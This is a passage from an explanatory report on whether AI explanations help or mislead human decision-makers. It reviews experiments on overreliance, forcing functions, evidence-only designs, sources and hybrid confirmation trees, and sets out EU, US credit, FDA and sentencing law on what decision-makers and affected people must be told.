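Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the wording of an explanation matters. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

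Accuracy was about the same in every group, although the team had expected persuasive text to lower it. But people followed the AI significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. The extremely persuasive text had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Since even a neutral explanation made people follow the AI more, a bank can't avoid the problem just by banning exaggerated language.

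More reliance on a mostly accurate AI should have raised accuracy. Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 right answers and lose 1.5, a net gain of 2. In this experiment, the extra reliance seems to have come mostly when the AI was wrong, which would cancel the gain. Marusich and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. If it is correct, the explanations made people worse at telling good advice from bad, even though they learned the right answer after every case.

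About 30% of the people who saw only predictions did better than the AI, as did 31% of those who saw neutral explanations. In the two groups that saw persuasive explanations, 22.5% and 24% did better than the AI, though these differences could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading the most persuasive text. Newer models came out before the experiment ended, but Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with GPT-4o's and don't expect newer models to produce very different results.

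### A change in what people look at

Explanations can also affect how people reason about later cases. In *Expl(AI)ned* (2023), Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz had laypeople play an investment game and real estate professionals estimate asking prices for German apartments. Some participants saw only an AI's predictions, while others also saw how much each feature contributed to them. The explanations changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information, and some of these changes carried over to related decisions.

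People were also more willing to learn from explanations that confirmed their existing beliefs, so mistaken beliefs could persist or grow stronger. Suppose a loan officer wrongly thinks that all freelancers are bad risks. An explanation that shows points deducted for irregular income might strengthen her belief, but she might ignore one that shows points added for a freelancer's long record of steady work. Over many loan applications, her mistaken belief could do more harm than a single bad recommendation.

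### Making people think first

If people accept explanations without much thought, a system could interrupt them before they decide. Psychologists call such an interruption a cognitive forcing function. Hospitals already use some, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", in which a doctor pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and picked a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave their carbohydrate content and flavor as reasons. It misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

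In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people decided first and could then revise their choice, clicked a button if they wanted the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
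| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its advice with an explanation did far worse than people without AI. The experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of this harm came from the explanation. Forcing steps removed nearly half of the harm but barely changed accuracy across all meals.

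The reason must be that people used good advice less. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people were right on about 72% of the other meals when they saw the advice immediately, and 67% with a forcing step. A forcing step is therefore worthwhile only if accepting the AI's mistakes does more harm than rejecting its correct advice. In a hospital, that might be true of a drug that is fatal to a few patients and mildly helpful to the rest.

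People rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the whole task, including the replacement, forcing steps clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose from 2% to 11%. Accuracy for others rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

A 30-second wait on each of forty cases would add 20 minutes to a judge's morning, and she might not use the time to read the file. Asking a radiologist to record her own opinion first adds less time, because she has to read the film anyway. A button adds almost none, but the neurosurgery study suggests that doctors may press it mainly when they already disagree with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three steps, so there is little reason to choose the wait. There may also be quicker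 measures. According to Marusich and colleagues, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found that permanent disclaimers tended to improve reliance on language models, while other interventions could reduce overreliance but made decisions slower.

Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion doesn't guarantee that they will read the explanation afterwards. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 283 people predicted which university students would drop out. They made an initial choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then typically took about six seconds to make a final choice. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

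This test was rather unfair because the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice in that case, which gave them little reason to read on. In general, people spent only about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them, so they gave the least scrutiny to mistakes they shared with it.

Skimming didn't seem to hurt people's performance. They were right 65.5% of the time before seeing the advice and 72.3% of the time after, about as often as the AI. Those who made the final choice in under two seconds were right more often than those who took over 20, probably because easy cases took less time. Spillner and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier work. Green and Chen found that deciding before seeing the advice improved performance, while Fogliato and colleagues found that it made people less likely to agree with the AI.

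### Evidence without a recommendation

A more radical remedy is to stop giving recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed a design called evaluative AI, in which the decision-maker chooses a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system may also rule out unlikely options or suggest ones the person hasn't considered. A dermatologist could ask what evidence supports melanoma, then what evidence supports a harmless mole, without learning which diagnosis the AI would choose.

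*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for images of skin lesions. It measures evidence by its "weight", which compares how likely a finding *e* is if a diagnosis *h* is right with how likely it is if the diagnosis is wrong:

$$w(h:e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that 60% of melanomas and 20% of harmless moles have an irregular border. The ratio is 3, so an irregular border has a weight of 1.1 in favor of melanoma. If 30% of melanomas and 60% of harmless moles have an even color, an even color has a weight of −0.7. If the two findings are independent within each group, a lesion with both has a total weight of 0.4, which multiplies the odds of melanoma versus a harmless mole by 1.5.

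A doctor who adds up the weights and accounts for how common melanoma is will reach the recommendation the system withheld. With only two options, the design may therefore hide very little. It should make more difference when there are many possible diagnoses and the doctor has to decide which to consider.

The experimental results are mixed. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) found that people used the evidence more often when they saw it without a recommendation. They also noticed when the evidence for two options was about equally strong, which a single recommendation can conceal. But using the evidence more doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found that evidence alone didn't significantly improve decisions compared with either no AI or evidence plus a recommendation, and that people made limited use of the evidence.

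Partial explanations are a compromise in which the system gives part of its reasoning and leaves the person to complete it. One version explains a single answer without saying what the answer is. In *From Evidence to Decision*, people who saw this version often ignored the explanation and looked only at the features, since it is hard to interpret evidence without knowing what it is evidence for. Partial explanations worked better in an earlier experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, in which the explanation pointed more directly to the answer. They may therefore be useful only for tasks where the missing step is easy.

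Evidence for and against each option also takes time to read. A doctor with a puzzling patient might spend ten minutes comparing four diagnoses and be glad of the help. A radiologist with a long list of routine films would have to read both sides of an argument about each one, even though most are normal. Judges at bail hearings already hear arguments from both sides, so another set may add little. A loan officer with several days to decide could more easily find time to read the evidence, at least for applications near the threshold.

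### Sources and visible contradictions

Language models often give supporting details with their answers, and some link to web pages. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested these features with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers prepared right and wrong responses from an invented AI called Theta.

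| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Minutes per question when Theta was wrong | 0.89 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. People often agreed with wrong answers partly because the team had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

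The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. Theta was right half the time, so sources alone worked best. People got 52.6% of final answers right with sources alone, compared with 47.7% with an explanation alone. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get 72.1% right with an explanation alone, 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both. Adding sources to an explanation helped whether Theta was right or wrong, so designers who show an explanation have good reason to show sources too.

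Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source, though. When people did open one, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes rather than 1.1). If Theta was wrong, they found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they left the links closed. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so. The links also led to mostly accurate pages, which a hospital or bank couldn't assume.

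An extra minute of checking per case is too much for a judge who has only a few minutes for each defendant, but the designer can make checking quicker. For example, if a language model's output for a loan officer includes the claim that an applicant missed two payments in March, a link could open the credit report at the right line so that she could confirm the claim in a few seconds.

Some of Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest systems could highlight such contradictions.

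The evidence for highlighting contradictions is thin, though the idea seems promising because it would take the reader almost no time. The contradictions occurred by chance in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so those questions may have been easier. Most people still accepted the wrong answer, even though the numbers that disproved it were in front of them. Highlighting contradictions also can't help readers spot a false explanation that is consistent.

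### Explaining why the AI is unsure

A doctor can see from a confidence figure that an AI is unsure, but not why. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the reasons for an AI's uncertainty would help people decide when to use its verdict. The 208 participants each judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents they could open. One group also saw an ordinary explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of which passages made the model more or less certain.

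Participants could either use the AI's verdict or ask for more research. The table shows how often they used it.

| | Certainty figure only | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| AI wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |

None of the differences between the groups was significant. The uncertainty explanations were also hard to follow, and some participants found them contradictory. For example, one claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false with 31% certainty. Its explanation cited a headline denying that a professor had said so, then used the part of that headline that repeated the claim as evidence that the claim was true. This may accurately describe why the model was uncertain, but it gives the reader little help.

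The documents seem to have been more useful. People said they used them in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Kim's participants behaved very differently, probably because the documents in this study opened on the same screen rather than on another website. Among participants who saw no written explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations may therefore save time by acting as summaries, but they can also lead people to skip the evidence.

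Everyone in this experiment had the documents, so it doesn't measure how much the documents improved decisions. Participants also faced no penalty for asking for more research, while in a hospital that could mean another scan and a delay. Evidence can also mislead people in the same way as a persuasive explanation. Participants sometimes trusted a document because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had hidden its source.

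Participants had up to five minutes for each claim. In an early version of the study without a time limit, people often read the documents and took little notice of the AI, so Warren and colleagues added the limit and changed the question to direct attention back to the AI. Reading the evidence and largely ignoring the AI may work well for a loan officer with several days, but a child welfare team with minutes for each family can't do that.

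### Letting the person and the AI judge separately

In all these designs, people have to decide whether the AI is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes the hybrid confirmation tree, a procedure that avoids this question. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and settles it. The result is the same as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person is needed only when the first two votes differ.

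The researchers tested the procedure on 10 existing datasets, including diagnoses of skin cancer and predictions of rearrest, but haven't tried it with people making new decisions. For every possible pair of people who had judged a case without AI, they calculated what the tree would have decided. On average, the tree was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice. It did better in all 10 datasets, though the advantage in one was only 0.3 points.

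The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree. The table shows what happened in an average hundred cases.

| | Cases | Right after seeing the AI's advice | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 21 | 34% | 71% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 13 | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own opinion. This helped when the AI was wrong, but it also led them to reject correct advice two times out of three. An independent second person agreed with the AI's correct answers much more often, because she had no earlier opinion to defend. Based on the figures in the table, the advised person gets about 17.5 of the 34 disagreements right and the tree gets about 21.

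The tree is therefore worse than advice at catching the AI's mistakes. It still does better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, so there was more to gain from accepting its right answers than from catching its mistakes. A hospital that is mainly worried about the AI's errors might prefer the advised doctor. But the tree found more of the true positives, such as cancers, in every dataset.

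In half the datasets, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, the same forcing step that Buçinca and colleagues tested. People's reluctance to abandon their first answer may explain some of the results. The tree might have a smaller advantage over people who see the advice immediately, because they have no first answer to defend.

### Where the tree lost to explained advice

Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 versions. The tree was more accurate than these people in 11 of the 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. All three losses came from Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time and the AI 87%. A tiebreaker who is almost guessing will reject about half of the AI's right answers. The tree's biggest loss, 6 points, was to people who saw the AI's answer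 and a statement of its accuracy.

If the people and the AI make unrelated mistakes, the share of cases the tree gets right is

$$ah + (1-a)h^2 + a(1-h)h$$

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the accuracy of each person. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the second sides with the AI. For hotel reviews this gives about 70%, so it would have been much better to accept every answer from the AI. For loan officers who are right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time, it gives 82.6%, slightly better than the AI alone.

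Rearranging the formula shows that the tree beats the AI alone only if

$$\left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^2 > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

If officers are right 70% of the time, the tree is worth the extra work only when the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. As models improve, officers will need to be more accurate to justify that work. The formula also ignores the fact that real officers tend to find the same applications difficult.

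Winning 11 of 16 comparisons makes the tree look stronger than it is. Only four of the wins were clear, meaning that the interval around the difference excluded zero. Three of those four were over displays that gave an explanation without the AI's answer, so people didn't have the advice that the tree used. The fourth was over explained advice to dermatologists, by about 3 points. Two of the tree's three losses were also clear.

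The comparison is also uneven because the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues didn't test letting advised people also get a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so some of the gain may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments separate.

If dermatologists needed a tiebreaker for a third of their patients and each judgment took three minutes, a hundred patients would take an extra hour and forty minutes. A hospital where two doctors already read every image would save time, because the second would read only the disputed ones. It could also reserve that job for its best doctors. In the data, the least accurate people gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when the tiebreaker was one of the best performers, and lost about one point when the tiebreaker was as weak as they were. A bank could likewise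 send disputed applications to a senior officer. This would be harder for courts, because a second judge would have to study the file and perhaps hear the lawyers before the court could release a defendant.

Another arrangement needs only one person. Using answers from the puzzle experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* calculated what would happen if the AI's answer were accepted whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer were kept otherwise. This policy would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers calculated this after the experiment and didn't test the policy on a new group. The policy also leaves the AI alone to decide the cases where it is most confident, including those where it is wrong.

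## What information does the law require decision-makers to receive?

European and American laws rarely entitle decision-makers to the reasons for a particular AI recommendation. When these laws do require reasons, they usually go to the person affected, after the decision. European data protection law gives people a right to information about some decisions that a computer makes alone, and the European Union's AI Act covers what the people overseeing an AI system must be able to understand. If a bank let an AI system decide the loan applications it was most confident about and sent the rest to loan officers, different laws would therefore protect the two groups of applicants. American law has separate rules for medical software, credit and sentencing.

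### The people who use and oversee a system in Europe

The AI Act distinguishes between a system's provider, usually the company that built it, and its deployer, the organization that uses it. A bank that buys a credit model is a deployer. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that could lower that accuracy or cause harm. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people and the specifications for its input data. The provider must describe the system's capacity to give information relevant to explaining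 its output, but only "where applicable". A system that gives no reasons for individual cases might therefore comply if deployers can interpret its output in some other way.

The input specifications may be the most useful item for a loan officer, because she could use them to check whether the model already accounts for a fact such as Robert's new permanent contract. But the instructions go to the bank, and Article 13 doesn't require the bank to show them to her.

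Article 13 is based on the assumption that people who know a system's limits will use it appropriately. In Jin and colleagues' study, neurosurgeons saw how the AI had performed in tests, but on the scans it got wrong, they were right less often with its advice than without it.

*Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. These overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

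These duties are based on the assumption that someone who understands the output and knows about automation bias can recognize when to overrule the system. The experiments give little support for this, since explanations did not significantly reduce the harm biased predictions did to clinicians' accuracy. Warnings might help slightly more, because permanent disclaimers tended to improve people's reliance on language models.

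Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. The people verifying a match already know the system's answer, unlike the tiebreaker in Berger and colleagues' confirmation tree.

### When the European duties apply

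The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm COBALT lists credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas affected. For high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Another law firm, Reed Smith, confirms that this group still includes medical devices.

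Many systems could remain exempt from the duties for longer. The Act covers a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could install a credit model in November 2027, leave its design unchanged and not have to give its loan officers any of this information. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

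A duty to train staff already applies, but the omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, whereas now they must take measures to help them develop that knowledge. This change may matter more than the delay to Article 13, since the child welfare workers in Colorado learned what their model left out before they started using it.

### The person affected by the decision

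*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output affects them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 covers the decision as well as the prediction. If the toy model gives Robert a score of 41 and a loan officer refuses him, the bank can't fully explain the refusal with a table of feature contributions. It also has to explain how the officer used the score. Article 86 may therefore require loan officers to give explanations more often than it helps them receive any.

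The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it generally won't help a patient whose doctor used an AI medical device that is high-risk under product safety law. It is also unclear whether the right already applies. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so someone refused a loan in October 2026 would have a safer claim under data protection law.

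Article 86 assumes that an organization can say how much the AI influenced a decision. That is hard to know from a single case. In Dane County, the judge agreed with the risk score in most cases even when the judge could not see it.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, at least when a computer makes the decision alone and it has legal or similarly significant effects. This rule can still apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An applicant therefore has a stronger claim to know how a score was produced if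 loan officers routinely follow it.

In February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract in Austria. The phone company refused the customer after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit reference agency, assessed her creditworthiness automatically. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court had already ruled that the agency hadn't told her enough, and the court responsible for enforcing that ruling asked the Court what the agency had to provide.

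According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to give her a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

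A suitable explanation for Robert might be "If your last credit inquiry had been two months old, you would have passed." He could wait two months and apply again. The ruling assumes that the person affected can use such information to understand and challenge the decision. Haag's meta-analysis found no sign that counterfactuals made decision-makers more accurate, but it didn't test whether they help applicants challenge a refusal.

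### A correct reason for refusing Robert

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, also require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's minimum score is not enough. The reasons must be the ones that actually led to the refusal, but under the official commentary, the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

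Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons from a scoring model in several ways. For example, it can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who just passed. Suppose people who just passed the toy model had an average credit rating of 80, card balances at 31% of their limits and three months since their last inquiry, for a total of 53 points. Robert's 41 points break down as follows.

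| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| External risk estimate | +6 | −2 |
| Card balances | +7 | +5 |
| Months since last inquiry | −20 | −15 |
| Total difference | −7 | −12 |

Robert's credit rating counts in his favor in one column and against him in the other, and both columns are correct. The recent inquiry is the main reason in both columns, so the bank can meet its duty by writing "recent credit inquiry".

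That reason is useless to the loan officer, who saw the inquiry in Robert's credit report before she looked at the score. It doesn't show that the model deducted 20 points for the inquiry, that Robert missed approval by only nine points, or that 41 of every 100 applicants with his score repay. It also doesn't help her judge whether the deduction was fair. If Robert was only comparing interest rates and never took out another loan, the inquiry may mean very little. She would have to ask him to find out, and the required reason doesn't indicate that his answer could change the decision.

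A reason can also be less useful to the applicant than the law assumes. The notice is partly meant to help people correct errors or improve their chances next time, but Kurzelewski and Radzikowski found that changing the main feature doesn't always change the output.

### Can a doctor review the basis of a recommendation?

American medical law comes closest to requiring explanations that a decision-maker can use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must support a health professional's decisions and let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations. The developer must not intend the professional to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyzes medical images can't qualify, so the exemption wouldn't cover the heat maps that Jin and colleagues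 tested, however clear they were.

For a program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's diagnosis and allergies, FDA guidance recommends that the developer describe the program's logic in plain language, along with the data behind it and its validation results. The program should also point out missing or unusual patient information. The FDA considers software for urgent, critical decisions unsuitable for the exemption from medical device regulation because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

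A program that fails the test can still reach hospitals, but the FDA regulates it as a device. This gives developers an incentive to provide a reviewable explanation, because doing so may let them avoid regulatory scrutiny of the program's accuracy. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue, however, that doctors need validation more than explanations. The test depends on what the software enables and what its developer intends, and the developer doesn't have to show that doctors catch the software's mistakes.

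A doctor who can review a recommendation may not do so effectively. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed its wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

The FDA's 2022 guidance also treated a list of options more favorably than a single recommendation. A January 2026 revision relaxed this preference for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. The radiologists who saw a ranked list followed wrong diagnoses most often, even though a list seems to leave the doctor more room for judgment.

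### Warnings for judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence of Eric Loomis. A judge had ruled out probation for him partly because of his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the scores properly because the company that owned COMPAS kept its method secret. The court reasoned that he could at least check the information used to produce the scores, because it came from public records and his own answers.

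The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report containing COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
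- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

These warnings could make a judge more cautious, but they don't help her decide whether a particular score is too high. They also don't mention that COMPAS scores exclude the seriousness of the current crime, which a judge could consider herself.

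The ruling assumes that a judge can consider a score and still reach a sentence that other reasons independently support. None of the court trials tested this assumption, and Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz found that AI explanations can change how much weight people give to other information. A judge influenced by a high score could honestly list the offender's record and the seriousness of the crime as her reasons, without knowing whether she would have chosen the same sentence without the score.

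*Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. Under *Loomis*, judges receive a warning that the method is secret, while the later European ruling requires the Austrian agency to show the information it considers secret to an authority or a court.

### What happens to the doctor if she is wrong?

These rules don't require anyone to tell professionals whether following or rejecting the advice could get them sued, which many want to know. In *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) argue that designers should treat this information as part of what a decision-maker needs from an explanation. For example, a doctor may follow a recommendation because she thinks doing so protects her legally. But they say that when a hospital builds its own system, the doctor is fully liable as the final decision-maker. She should know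 that before she defers to the system.

"Legally informative" information describes the relevant laws and rights. "Legally actionable" information could become evidence, though it isn't about the law itself. An example is a doctor's notes on why she rejected the AI's diagnosis. If she knows that a court may read those notes, she has a reason to record what she observed in the patient.

Mansi and colleagues cite research showing that doctors who fear lawsuits already order more tests and refer more patients to specialists, which raises costs but doesn't appear to improve care. Information about liability could reduce these extra tests and referrals if doctors currently overestimate their risk, but it could also make their decisions worse.

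Suppose a doctor thinks the AI has a probability *p* of being right, that she is right otherwise, and that either mistake would harm the patient equally. For the patient's sake, she should follow the AI only if *p* is above 50%. But suppose a mistake costs her *k* times as much personally if she made it by overruling the AI. Her own expected cost is lower if she follows the AI whenever

$$p > \frac{1}{k+1}$$

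If *k* is 10, she protects herself by following any advice with more than a 9% chance of being right. An accurate notice about her liability would then encourage her to accept advice she believes is probably wrong.

Mansi and colleagues argue their case without testing any such notice. They recommend that lawyers, researchers and developers work together to study lawsuits and reports of harm and find out what professionals need to know. A hospital could start by explaining its liability policy in training, where doctors can ask questions, rather than on the screen where they make diagnoses. If the policy penalizes doctors more for overruling the AI than for following it, the hospital should change the policy before explaining it.
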